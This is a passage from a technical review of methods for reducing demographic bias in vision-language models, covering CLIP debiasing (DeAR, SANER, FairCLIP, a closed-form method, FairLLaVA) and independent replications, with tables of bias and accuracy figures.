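Every value fell, but the method worked best on the kind of picture used in training, with drops of 26% to 71% on FairFace and only 7% to 25% on PATA. For negative captions and gender, the favoured group's share fell from about 72% to 58% on FairFace. On PATA it fell from about 64% to 63%, a change that a user would be unlikely to notice.

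MaxSkew also misses some harm. For negative captions and race on FairFace, the most under-represented group became even rarer, with its skew falling from −5.12 to −6.28. In FLAVA, another VLM that Seth and colleagues tested, MaxSkew for race and positive captions rose from 0.48 to 0.59. They attribute such rises to overcorrection, in which the advantage passes from one group to another. In a third model, ALBEF, the favoured age group switched from young to old people.

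On average, accuracy fell modestly. CLIP's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.8% on ImageNet and from 62.9% to 60.1% on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy in recognizing facial emotions fell more, from 43.8% to 39.6%. On CIFAR-100, the classes that lost accuracy were the ones that describe people. The error rate for the class "man" rose from 45% to 71%.

Seth and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works, since a model that cannot detect gender should have trouble recognising a man. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the lost accuracy still matters to anyone who needs to find pictures of men, and an average over 100 classes hides it. Correcting the attributes one after another, with a separate residual for each, reduced accuracy far more, to 44.4% on ImageNet.

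The one example of a changed decision comes from a photograph of medical staff. An object detector based on the original CLIP found a woman when given the word "nurse" but not "doctor". With the debiased vectors, it found both men and women for both words. Seth and colleagues note that a lower detection threshold might have produced the same result with the original model.

The debiased vectors probably still contain gender information. Adding a linear correction to a vector is a linear transformation, which can be reversed unless it completely removes some direction. A newly trained linear classifier could therefore recover gender about as well as before. Seth and colleagues show plots in which the groups overlap after debiasing, but they do not report training a new classifier on the debiased vectors.

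Both methods also depend on many settings. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) criticises DeAR for needing several, including the learning rate and the weights of the three goals, because adversarial training is sensitive to them. These settings are also easy to get wrong. For example, the supplementary material of *Target Bias Is All You Need* describes a re-implementation of Berg and colleagues' method with the learning rates of the tokens and the adversary swapped.

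### Debiasing without labelled images

People labelled every picture in FairFace and similar datasets by gender, race and age. Such labels are scarce and raise their own ethical problems. SANER, by Hirota and colleagues, avoids them by taking the protected attribute from the wording of captions, and it uses no adversary.

The method starts with an ordinary caption, such as "A woman is eating salad." Software uses word lists to write a neutral version, "A person is eating salad," and a version for each group, here "a woman" and "a man". A small network then learns to correct CLIP's text vector for the neutral sentence so that it is equally similar to the vectors of the group versions. The loss is the standard deviation of these similarities, which is zero when they are equal. If the neutral sentence has a similarity of 0.90 to the "man" version and 0.84 to the "woman" version, the loss is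 0.03.

Because the method targets only neutral sentences, a query for "a female doctor" should keep its meaning. DeAR is meant to remove gender from every picture, even when the user asks about gender.

Hirota and colleagues trained the network on 170,624 captioned pictures of people from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, in about five hours on one graphics processor. They report these values of gender MaxSkew over the top 1,000 results:

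| Type of query | FairFace, before / after | PATA, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives ("clever") | 0.229 / 0.089 | 0.121 / 0.054 |
| Occupations ("nurse") | 0.337 / 0.145 | 0.187 / 0.095 |
| Activities ("cooking") | 0.195 / 0.077 | 0.107 / 0.033 |

For occupations on FairFace, the favoured gender's share fell from about 70% to 58%. Bias fell nearly as much on PATA as on FairFace, unlike with DeAR. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their captions. In line with that explanation, training on half the data left more bias, with a MaxSkew of 0.157 for adjectives on FairFace. By comparison, Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on only ten adjectives.

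Racial and age bias were harder to reduce. On FairFace, racial MaxSkew for adjectives fell from 0.622 to 0.493, and age MaxSkew fell from 1.111 to 0.960. The most favoured age group still appeared in the results 2.6 times as often as it would in an even split, possibly because SANER's training sentences contrast only "young" and "old", while FairFace divides people into many more age groups.

ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%. As with Berg and colleagues' tokens, preserving accuracy depended on additional losses, here a reconstruction loss and CLIP's contrastive loss. Without them, accuracy fell to 58.8%. The two losses also improved fairness, lowering gender MaxSkew for adjectives from 0.157 to 0.089. With the contrastive loss alone, MaxSkew was 0.180, so most of the fairness benefit came from the reconstruction loss, which keeps the text vectors close to the originals.

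Hirota and colleagues also put the debiased text encoder into Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They asked for pictures of people in various occupations without naming a gender, and human workers labelled the results. The distance from an even gender split fell from 0.51 to 0.39. For a single occupation, that would mean going from about 86 pictures in 100 of the more common gender to about 78. This bias fell by much less than the bias in the search rankings. When the prompt specified a gender, every picture still matched it.

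SANER does not modify the image encoder, and Hirota and colleagues leave debiasing models like LLaVA to future work. Its success suggests that the additional losses matter at least as much as how a method removes the attribute, and it provides little evidence about adversaries.

### A test with diagnoses

Search rankings have no correct answer, so these experiments cannot show whether debiasing leads to better decisions about people. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) applies an adversary to CLIP for a task with correct answers, detecting glaucoma in images of the retina. Its data came from 10,000 eye scans with doctors' notes. The adversary predicts race, gender, ethnicity and language from the image vector. The method also adds a statistical penalty on the link between image vectors and these attributes, and a contrastive loss that teaches the text encoder to ignore demographic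 details in the notes.

With all the parts together, accuracy and fairness across races improved over ordinary CLIP. The area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it, rose from 68.4% to 74.0%. The demographic parity gap for race fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percentage points, and the measure of unequal error rates fell from 13.0 to 7.0, but both measures got worse for ethnicity.

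The adversary appears to contribute little. Averaged over the four attributes, the parity gap was 7.1 points for ordinary CLIP and 8.6 with the adversary alone. It was 6.4 with the other two parts but without the adversary, and 5.1 with all three. Results varied by one to five points between training runs, so the difference between 6.4 and 5.1 could be due to chance.

Elhabebe and colleagues then tested the image encoder on 1,158 colour photographs of the retina from patients in Egypt, using a simple classifier trained on its vectors. The parity gap for gender was 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for ordinary CLIP. The gap for age was also smaller, even though the adversary had never predicted age. But the area under the curve was lower, at 71.7% compared with 75.1% for ordinary CLIP. The second loss, which had protected accuracy on the original data, did not protect it on this new type of image.

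Most research on CLIP still uses the older kind of test. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) measures bias on FairFace and UTKFace and performance on ImageNet and Flickr, but also uses FACET, a more varied set of photographs. On tests like these, a developer can lower a chosen bias score within a few hours with little drop in accuracy, if the pictures resemble the training data and a second loss term preserves the model's other abilities.

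## Independent comparisons, replications and non-adversarial rivals

Most of the results in the previous section come from the people who designed the methods. Two other teams tested the tokens that Berg and colleagues released, and both found much smaller effects than the original paper did. These tests are independent but not neutral, because each team had a rival method to promote.

### Testing the released tokens

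Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, compared the tokens with three alternatives that use no adversary:

- Feature removal, also known as CLIP-clip, deletes the entries of CLIP's vectors that carry the most information about gender.
- Fair PCA projects the vectors so that no linear function of them is correlated with gender. Two of the paper's authors had also helped to develop this method.
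- Query balancing leaves the model alone. To find doctors, it searches once for female doctors and once for male doctors, then takes half the results from each search.

The FairFace searches used words such as "CEO", "nurse" and "criminal". Skew in this table is the larger of the two genders' absolute skews. It therefore reflects the shortfall of the rarer gender and can exceed 0.693, the limit for MaxSkew. The second column shows what a single query with that skew would return.

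| Method | Skew (top 100) | Share of the rarer gender | ImageNet accuracy | Right Flickr photograph in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.64 | 10% | 63.8% | 55% |
| Adversarial tokens | 1.30 | 14% | 63.2% | 59% |
| Feature removal (400 of 512 entries kept) | 0.38 | 34% | 55.4% | 42% |
| Fair PCA | 0.23 | 40% | 63.8% | 51% |
| Query balancing | 0.04 | 48% | – | – |

The tokens preserved performance but left most of the bias in place. Ali and colleagues suggest that the released version gave too much weight to the image-text matching loss and too little to debiasing. They did not know what weight Berg and colleagues had used for the matching loss.

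The choice of queries may also matter, since Berg and colleagues trained on ten adjectives and many of these queries are occupations. But "criminal" was one of the ten training words, and the difference between CLIP's average scores for men and women on that word became more pronounced, with the test statistic rising from 327 to 453. The statistic fell from 3,269 to 385 for "secretary", but only from 4,142 to 3,762 for "nurse".

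The tokens also had little effect on CLIP's decisions. When CLIP chose between pairs of labels such as "doctor" and "nurse" for Flickr photographs, most methods reduced the difference between men and women, but the tokens did not. In searches for nine professions, the gender gap among the correct pictures in the top ten was 80 percentage points for the original CLIP, 73 with the tokens and 22 with balanced queries. In all three cases, at least 97% of the top ten pictures showed the right profession.

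Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, tested the same tokens on Google image results for occupations. They also trained an adversarial model, adapting Edwards and Storkey's method to CLIP. They measured gender bias as the difference between the numbers of men and women in the top 100 results, divided by 100, and racial bias in the same way, comparing people with fair and dark skin. Recall is the share of relevant pictures that the search finds.

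| Method | Gender, 45 occupations: bias / recall | Gender, 96 occupations: bias / recall | Race, 96 occupations: bias / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.62 / 58.3% | 0.36 / 46.2% | 0.50 / 46.2% |
| Adversarial tokens | 0.64 / 59.3% | 0.36 / 46.2% | 0.49 / 50.2% |
| Feature removal | 0.38 / 47.0% | 0.25 / 42.2% | 0.41 / 42.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0.23 / 44.0% | 0.26 / 37.8% | 0.49 / 43.3% |
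| Kong and colleagues' method | 0.14 / 50.3% | 0.12 / 42.1% | 0.10 / 37.9% |

The released tokens again had almost no effect. The newly trained adversary did much better on the first dataset, where the favoured gender's average share of search results fell from about 81% to 62%. This was the largest reduction by any method other than Kong and colleagues' own, but recall fell by a quarter. The adversary had almost no effect on racial bias.

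The poor results for the tokens show that one published model doesn't transfer well to occupations, not that adversarial training is weak in general. This matters to anyone who downloads the model expecting the bias to be gone.

### Independence and equal representation

Kong and colleagues also argue that a perfect adversary would not produce balanced search results. In a collection of 700 pictures of men and 300 of women, scores that are independent of gender would put about 70 pictures of men in the top 100. The bias measure would still be about 0.4, even though the adversarial training had succeeded.

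Their alternative, post-hoc bias mitigation, works on the scores the model has already produced. A classifier predicts the gender of the person in each picture, and the results page is then filled with pairs, each containing the best remaining pictures of a man and a woman. A picture with no identifiable gender can take a place if it matches the query better than the next pair does. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it depends on the classifier and on having enough relevant pictures of both groups.

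The argument is correct, but it is unclear how much it explains in these experiments. Kong and colleagues put the imbalance of the first collection at about 0.4 in one place but elsewhere give a male-to-female ratio of 61:49, which implies about 0.1. The adversary's 0.23 lies between these two values.

Pairing and query balancing are simple and hard to outperform for search, where the goal is often an even split between demographic groups. But neither provides a debiased vector that a developer could use for another task, and neither helps when a model has to make a decision about one person.

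### Over-debiasing

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) make a different criticism in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*. They argue that debiasing lowers the bias score but also makes the model worse at matching images with text, a problem they call over-debiasing.

They trace the problem to a mismatch between the biases in CLIP's image vectors and those in its text vectors. In association tests, the image vectors linked men with careers and women with family, while the significant biases in the text vectors concerned race and the link between gender and science. If a developer removes gender from the text vector for "doctor" but leaves the image vectors alone, the image vectors keep a gender component that the text vector no longer has. Feature removal changes both sets of vectors, but it deletes the same entries from each, which assumes that the biases are in the same entries.

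Their own method trains a small module that estimates the biased part of each vector and subtracts it. One loss makes the estimated image and text biases resemble each other. Another moves the vectors of sentences that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", closer together while preserving their match with images.

To judge both effects at once, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli propose a combined score, Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation (ABLE):

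ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/e^(−MaxSkew))

ABLE is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e^(−MaxSkew), which equals 1 when there is no skew, so a model must do well on both to score well. For the original CLIP below, accuracy is 0.683 and e^(−0.218) is 0.804, which gives an ABLE of 73.9%. The methods were trained on FairFace to remove gender bias, then tested on other FairFace pictures and on two datasets not used in training. Biased-prompts corrects only the text vectors, without training.

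| Method | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, UTKFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.31% | 73.87% |
| Feature removal | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.00% | 77.55% |
| Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.07% | 73.78% |
| Joint method | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.05% | 78.35% |

Biased-prompts fits the description of over-debiasing because it lost three points of accuracy for a moderate reduction in bias. Feature removal halved the bias on FairFace and lost only 0.3 points, so the description doesn't fit it, at least here. But it lost 3.8 points on a smaller version of CLIP and more than eight in Ali and colleagues' tests. How much accuracy a method loses seems to depend heavily on the encoder and on how much the developer removes.

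The evidence for the explanation is also mixed. When Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli left out the loss that aligns the two biases, gender MaxSkew on FairFace rose only from 0.080 to 0.095, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The alignment mattered more for race, where leaving it out raised MaxSkew from 0.353 to 0.492.

ABLE contains a value judgement about how to trade accuracy against fairness. Near the original CLIP's values, reducing MaxSkew by 0.017 makes up for losing one percentage point of accuracy. The score also favours larger models. A larger CLIP model without debiasing scores 79.14%, more than any model in the table.

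Every method reduced bias less on FACET, which contains full-body photographs in varied settings, than on FairFace. Even the joint method lowered MaxSkew by only 7% on FACET, compared with 63% on FairFace and 65% on UTKFace. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli did not test an adversarial method, so their results are not direct evidence of how well one would transfer. Debiasing can transfer between sets of face photographs, though. Their method, when trained on UTKFace, cut gender MaxSkew on FairFace by 54%, compared with 8% for Berg and colleagues' tokens.

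### The FairCLIP replication

The most thorough replication in this area concerns FairCLIP, a method without an adversary that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024 for diagnosing glaucoma from retinal images. This FairCLIP is unrelated to an earlier method for CLIP of the same name that Wang, Zhang and Sang published in 2022.

The 2024 method fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans paired with summaries of the doctors' notes. FairCLIP compares the distribution of the pairs' similarity scores in each demographic group with the distribution among all patients, and adds the distance between them to the training loss:

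L = L_CLIP + λ × Σ d(all patients, group)

The distance d is the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the work needed to move one distribution onto the other. If d is zero for every group, the scores have the same distribution in all of them.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found three differences between FairCLIP's published description and its code. The code rescaled each group's scores before comparing them. It also made each score depend on the other patients in the batch. Finally, it selected the best model using the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are. They corrected the selection step and ran the original code, then wrote a second version that followed the paper's description. They repeated each experiment three times. They also asked the original authors about their choices but received no reply.

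The table compares CLIP fine-tuned in the ordinary way with FairCLIP models trained using the original code. Each row uses a FairCLIP model trained for the attribute in that row. Gaps are in percentage points, and AUC is the area under the curve.

| Attribute | Demographic parity gap, CLIP / FairCLIP | Equalized odds gap, CLIP / FairCLIP | AUC, CLIP / FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 / 11.8 | 12.1 / 14.9 | 70.1% / 66.3% |
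| Gender | 3.0 / 5.7 | 6.2 / 9.4 | 70.1% / 65.7% |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 / 5.5 | 16.1 / 11.4 | 70.1% / 65.3% |
| Language | 7.4 / 5.3 | 17.4 / 9.3 | 70.1% / 64.2% |

AUC fell in every row. Both fairness gaps grew for race and gender and shrank for ethnicity and language, but they varied by several points between runs, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The ethnicity and language results are especially unreliable because more than 95% of the patients belong to the largest ethnic group and the largest language group.

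The language row also shows that fairness scores can improve while the model gets worse. Both gaps shrank, but the AUC for Spanish speakers fell from 62.8% to 50.9%, which is close to chance.

FairCLIP training for race greatly reduced the Sinkhorn distance it was designed to minimize, but it did not make the diagnoses fairer. The distance fell from about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning to 31 for Black patients, and from about 4,800 to 29 for Asian patients.

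Correcting the code did not make the method work well overall. The corrected version did well on gender, with a parity gap of 1.6 points and an AUC of 70.0%, but Bakker and colleagues had tuned its settings on gender. For race, its AUC was only 59.5%. Results with the original code on a larger version of CLIP were also mixed.

On the second dataset, FairFace, the models labeled faces as male or female, and all reached an AUC of about 98%. Training for race barely reduced the parity gap between races, from 22.7 to 22.4 points. The gap between age groups fell from 29.7 to 26.7 points when training covered age and race, but it fell almost as much, to 27.0, when training covered race alone.

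A likely reason for the failure is that FairCLIP equalises the wrong scores. During training, it compares each scan with the patient's notes. To make a diagnosis, CLIP compares the scan with "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". Equalising the distributions of the first kind of score doesn't guarantee equal distributions of the second.

FairCLIP has no adversary, so the replication is not evidence that adversarial training fails. But an adversary's error is also an indirect measure of fairness. Berg and colleagues' adversary receives scores for ten adjectives, but a developer who uses the model to label occupations relies on different scores. An adversary that receives the final predictions, as in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's design, avoids this particular problem.

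### Rivals without an adversary

Several newer methods for CLIP avoid adversarial training because it is unstable and needs pictures with demographic labels. The simplest of them replaces training with a formula. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, correct each vector in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" for each group in several ways, including "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor".
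2. CLIP encodes these sentences, and the average for each group becomes that group's prototype.
3. The difference between the prototypes gives the direction of gender.
4. The formula shrinks the part of the image or text vector that lies along this direction, then rescales the vector to length 1.

The formula also determines how much to shrink the gender part of a vector. Suppose that part has length 0.6 and the rest has length 0.8. Removing the gender part completely would lower the vector's cosine similarity to the original from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. The formula instead shrinks the gender part until its remaining length and the lost similarity are the same fraction of their maximum values, 0.6 and 0.2. Here that fraction is about 40%, so the gender part shrinks to 0.24 and the loss is 0.08.

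Lian and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and a text cannot change by more than

√(2 × image loss) + √(2 × text loss)

If both losses are 0.08, the limit is 0.8, which is a weak guarantee because cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that the guarantee concerns the geometry of the vectors and doesn't directly protect accuracy or recall.

Their experiments include the most useful direct comparison with an adversarial method. They ran Berg and colleagues' method and several rivals on the same version of CLIP. The protected attribute was gender on Flickr30K and gender and skin tone combined on COCO. MaxSkew here compares each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the collection.

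| Method | Flickr30K: MaxSkew / right photograph in top five | COCO: MaxSkew / right photograph in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.203 / 91.0% | 0.134 / 83.8% |
| Adversarial tokens | 0.129 / 87.2% | 0.128 / 77.2% |
| FairerCLIP | 0.122 / 87.9% | 0.102 / 76.8% |
| Feature removal | 0.117 / 87.7% | 0.099 / 76.1% |
| Closed-form method | 0.118 / 90.4% | 0.101 / 81.1% |

On Flickr30K, the two methods reduced bias by similar amounts. The favoured gender appeared 1.14 times as often as expected from its share of the collection with the adversarial tokens, and 1.13 times with the closed-form method. The main difference was in retrieval, where the adversarial tokens lost nearly four percentage points and the closed-form method less than one. On COCO, the tokens barely reduced bias and lost more than six points in retrieval.

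These results come from the closed-form method's own designers. They also differ from earlier tests of the tokens, in which retrieval on Flickr30K improved. Different matching-loss settings may explain the difference, and sensitivity to those settings is a disadvantage of the adversarial method.

FairerCLIP (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) minimises a statistical measure of the dependence between CLIP's vectors and the protected attribute, so the developer does not have to keep two networks in balance. According to Lian and colleagues, it still needs training and labelled data, and it does not limit how much performance can be lost. In their comparison, it reduced bias slightly more than the adversarial tokens on Flickr30K and clearly more on COCO, with similar retrieval performance.

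Neither FairerCLIP nor the closed-form method greatly changed the gap between men and women when CLIP classified photographs of people from FACET. The average difference in true-positive rates between men and women was 8.9 points for the original model, 9.2 with FairerCLIP and 8.3 with the closed-form method. For the class with the largest difference, the figures were 49.8, 50.1 and 47.5 points. Lian and colleagues did not include the adversarial tokens in this test.

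The closed-form method corrects images using a gender direction found in text, but image and text biases can differ. *CABIN* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a small network to turn text vectors into image vectors. It gives the network sentences that differ only in the protected attribute and uses the differences between the outputs to find where the attribute lies among the image vectors. It then removes those parts from each image's vector.

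The network learns from LAION-400M, a general collection of captioned web images, so it needs no demographic labels and should depend less on cropped face images. Pang and colleagues report that CABIN reduces bias in classification and retrieval while keeping performance competitive.

They justify the method with causal inference. Gender affects both the picture and the model's prediction, so they treat it as a confounder and adjust for it by averaging predictions over its possible values, weighted by how common each value is. The adjustment requires image vectors that are independent of gender. Removing a few directions may not make them independent, because a nonlinear classifier can sometimes recover an attribute that no linear one can detect.

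### The case for keeping an adversary

Fair PCA, the closed-form method and CABIN all remove directions, which can leave nonlinear traces of the attribute. An adversary with hidden layers can penalise those traces too, and this is one of the better arguments for using one. FairerCLIP shows that this ability is not unique to adversaries, since a measure of statistical dependence can also detect nonlinear relationships.

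Adversarial training can also target equalized odds, which accounts for the correct answer. But the closed-form method shrinks the gender direction by the same rule whether or not gender is related to the correct answer.

Methods that use sentences to find an attribute work only if CLIP has learned to match those sentences to images. It probably has for "a male doctor", but this is much less likely for the retina of a patient who speaks Spanish, where a developer has scans labelled with the patient's language but no phrase that CLIP would understand. An adversary can learn directly from the labels, although the one in Elhabebe and colleagues' glaucoma experiment contributed little.

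For ordinary image search, however, the evidence is stronger for the simpler methods. They reduced bias at least as much as the adversarial tokens in all three comparisons, and query balancing requires only one additional search.

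## Training generative models: do answers and decisions change?

A generative VLM produces text, so researchers can check whether debiasing changes the answers people receive. Reducing bias in an encoder's search rankings does not guarantee less biased answers, because the language model attached to the encoder has its own learned stereotypes.

### Debiased encoders inside generative models

One way to test the link is to put a debiased encoder into a generative VLM. Jung, Chai and Wang (2026) did this in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*. They used DeAR, a correction to CLIP's image vectors that Seth and colleagues trained against a classifier of race, gender and age. Jung and colleagues added the correction to the image encoders of two assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, and two captioning models, CLIP-CAP and BLIP. Each model then described thousands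 of photographs, each showing one person, and a description counted as an error if it used pronouns of the wrong gender.

| Model | Difference in error rate between men and women, before / after | Overall error rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.1 / 6.2 points | 6.1% / 6.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.5 / 3.5 points | 4.4% / 4.6% |
| CLIP-CAP | 2.1 / 2.9 points | 2.0% / 2.1% |
| BLIP | 2.1 / 8.1 points | 1.4% / 2.6% |

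DeAR did not narrow the gap in any of the four models. It doubled the gap in LLaVA and almost quadrupled it in BLIP. The captioning models' caption quality scores barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the larger gaps.

Jung and colleagues also asked the assistants directly whether the person was male or female. LLaVA answered correctly 87.6% of the time with DeAR and 87.0% without it, so the language model could still detect gender after the correction. DeAR only made LLaVA answer "male" somewhat more often, which lowered accuracy for women from 88.8% to 86.5% and raised it for men from 86.3% to 88.0%.

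Jung and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's word probabilities, which indicates how undecided the model is between words. The mean, spread and extremes were identical to four decimal places with and without DeAR. This casts doubt on the implementation, because a correction that changed the image vectors should have changed at least one of these figures.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues also put DeAR into LLaVA in *ViD* (2026), but got a very different result. The original model named a gender for every photograph in three datasets, while the model with DeAR did so for fewer than 2% of them. The model with DeAR also lost much of its general ability. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 50.0% because the model answered "yes" every time.

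The two results are hard to reconcile, possibly because LLaVA uses hundreds of vectors for different patches of a picture, while Seth and colleagues designed DeAR for CLIP's single vector for the whole picture. Each team had to adapt DeAR and compared it with its own competing method.

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests a baseline that uses no adversary. This baseline finds and deletes the directions that encode gender in a VLM's visual vectors. The test uses pairs of synthetic pictures that differ only in the person's gender. For each picture, the model chooses between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. Bias is the difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities the model gives the same occupation for the two pictures.

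| Method | LLaVA-1.5: bias / accuracy | Qwen3-VL: bias / accuracy | InternVL2: bias / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.2 / 68.5% | 15.7 / 77.7% | 16.2 / 76.1% |
| Gender directions deleted | 22.4 / 68.7% | 15.5 / 76.7% | 16.0 / 75.9% |
| Prompt asking for an explanation of possible bias | 13.6 / 62.1% | 7.4 / 69.9% | 14.2 / 75.7% |
| Counterfactual ensemble | 7.9 / 68.9% | 4.1 / 76.0% | 9.1 / 78.8% |

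Deleting the directions hardly changed the answers. Xiao and colleagues' own method, the counterfactual ensemble, uses similar directions but cut bias by 44% to 74%. It shifts the visual vectors towards the other gender, runs the language model on the original and shifted versions, and combines the two sets of word probabilities. The visual vectors therefore seem to influence the biased answers, but the language model can still detect gender after a linear deletion.

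The comparison is imperfect because the ensemble also takes its predictions from an earlier layer of the language model, and because Xiao and colleagues chose the size of the shift using a tenth of each test set. Even so, these experiments give little reason to expect that a correction to the encoder will carry over to a generative model's answers.

### An adversary inside the language model

A developer can instead place the adversary after the model combines image and text. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a VLM that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Such reports seldom mention race or gender, but models can predict a patient's race from the X-ray. The bias here is a performance gap between demographic groups.

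Group size does not explain the gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, the larger of the study's two X-ray datasets, Black patients almost always received the most accurate reports, although the data contain more than twice as many white patients. Giving more weight to rare groups might not help.

FairLLaVA tries to reduce the mutual information between the protected attribute, a, and the language model's hidden state, h, which is its internal vector at a middle layer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about the other:

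I(a; h) = average of ln [P(a, h) / (P(a) × P(h))]

It is zero if the two are independent. Nobody can compute it exactly for vectors this large, so Bhosale and colleagues estimate it with a small classifier, φ, that predicts the attribute from the hidden state:

Estimate = average ln φ(a | the patient's own h) − average ln φ(a | another patient's h)

Suppose there are two equally common groups and the classifier gives the correct group a probability of 90%. The first average is ln 0.9, or −0.11. For the second, half of the randomly chosen patients belong to the same group and half to the other, so the average is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2, or −1.20. The estimate is the difference between the averages, about 1.1. If the classifier cannot do better than 50%, both averages are −0.69 and the estimate is zero.

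In each training step, the classifier first learns to predict the attribute while the VLM stays fixed. Then the classifier stays fixed while the VLM learns to lower the estimate and to predict the words of the real report. Within the VLM, training changes only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model and a set of small matrices added to the language model (LoRA).

This method fits the definition of adversarial debiasing, with φ as the adversary, although Bhosale and colleagues present it as an alternative to adversarial methods. In standard adversarial debiasing, the main model lowers only the first average, whereas FairLLaVA also subtracts the second, which represents what the classifier would guess for anyone.

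The second average does not prevent the flipping that Seth and colleagues saw. If the VLM led the classifier to give the correct group a probability of only 10%, the estimate would fall below zero, to about −1.1. FairLLaVA relies on retraining the classifier at every step to undo such flips.

The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR. Each cell gives two measures of accuracy, GREEN and RadGraph-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors, and RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and body parts in the generated report with those in the real one. Each gap is the difference between the scores of the best and worst groups.

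| Method | Race gap: GREEN / RadGraph | Age gap: GREEN / RadGraph | Gender gap: GREEN / RadGraph | Overall: GREEN / RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing (LLaVA-Rad) | 8.0 / 6.2 | 16.9 / 20.0 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 35.8 / 29.8 |
| More weight for rare groups | 5.5 / 5.3 | 14.9 / 8.6 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 24.4 / 20.8 |
| Resampling to equalise groups | 15.3 / 7.7 | 16.1 / 7.5 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 34.6 / 25.6 |
| Frozen adversary | 3.0 / 3.5 | 11.3 / 1.6 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 9.4 / 10.6 |
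| FairLLaVA | 10.0 / 3.5 | 12.3 / 5.6 | 1.8 / 0.5 | 34.3 / 28.5 |

FairLLaVA narrowed five of the six gaps and lost less than two points of overall accuracy. The sixth, the race gap on GREEN, grew from 8.0 to 10.0. Differences in age and gender between racial groups may partly explain this. When Bhosale and colleagues compared patients of the same age group and gender, the race gap fell from 6.3 to 4.8. Chance may also have contributed, because the test data include only 77 cases from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients, and the gap between the best and worst groups is sensitive to errors in small groups.

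On PadChest, the other X-ray dataset, the method made almost no difference. The GREEN gap between age groups went from 31.5 to 30.5, and the gap between men and women from 4.8 to 4.6.

These raw gaps are more informative than the paper's main measure, which divides the overall score by one plus the gap. By that measure, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B beats FairLLaVA on GREEN for both race and age, although its overall score is only 16.1. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can favor poor models.

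The diagnoses show a more worrying pattern. Pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, was present in 82.3% of the real reports for women and 74.5% for men. FairLLaVA reported it for 83.9% of women and 80.4% of men. The difference shrank from 7.8 points to 3.5 because FairLLaVA added more diagnoses in men than in women. Training the hidden state to be independent of gender could have this effect when base rates differ. But Bhosale and colleagues give no equivalent figures for the model before debiasing, so the cause is uncertain.

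They also do not report how well a newly trained classifier could recover race, age or gender from the hidden states. Their own classifier has about 57,000 weights, while the language model has seven billion and could easily detect patterns that the classifier misses.

### Retraining the answers without an adversary

Other researchers train directly on the answers. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked assistants whether the person in a photograph had a certain personality trait or skill, or was suited to a certain occupation. The assistants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers chose questions that a photograph cannot answer, such as whether someone is greedy, and removed pictures that revealed the person's job.

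They counted a trait as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between pictures of men and women. They then tried five remedies on five models:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the layers of the language model.
- LoRA fine-tuning adjusts only small added matrices.
- Prompt tuning trains 20 vectors and inserts them into the prompt, much like Berg and colleagues' tokens for CLIP.
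- Pruning deletes the parts of the network that contribute to bias but matter least for general performance.
- Instructions ask the model not to judge people by gender, race or appearance.

The table gives the average share of traits, skills and occupations with a significant bias, followed by scores on four tests of general ability.

| Method | Biased traits / skills / occupations | MMBench | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
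|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 86% / 48% / 56% | 0.60 | 1,774 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Instructions | 80% / 40% / 41% | 0.53 | 1,728 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
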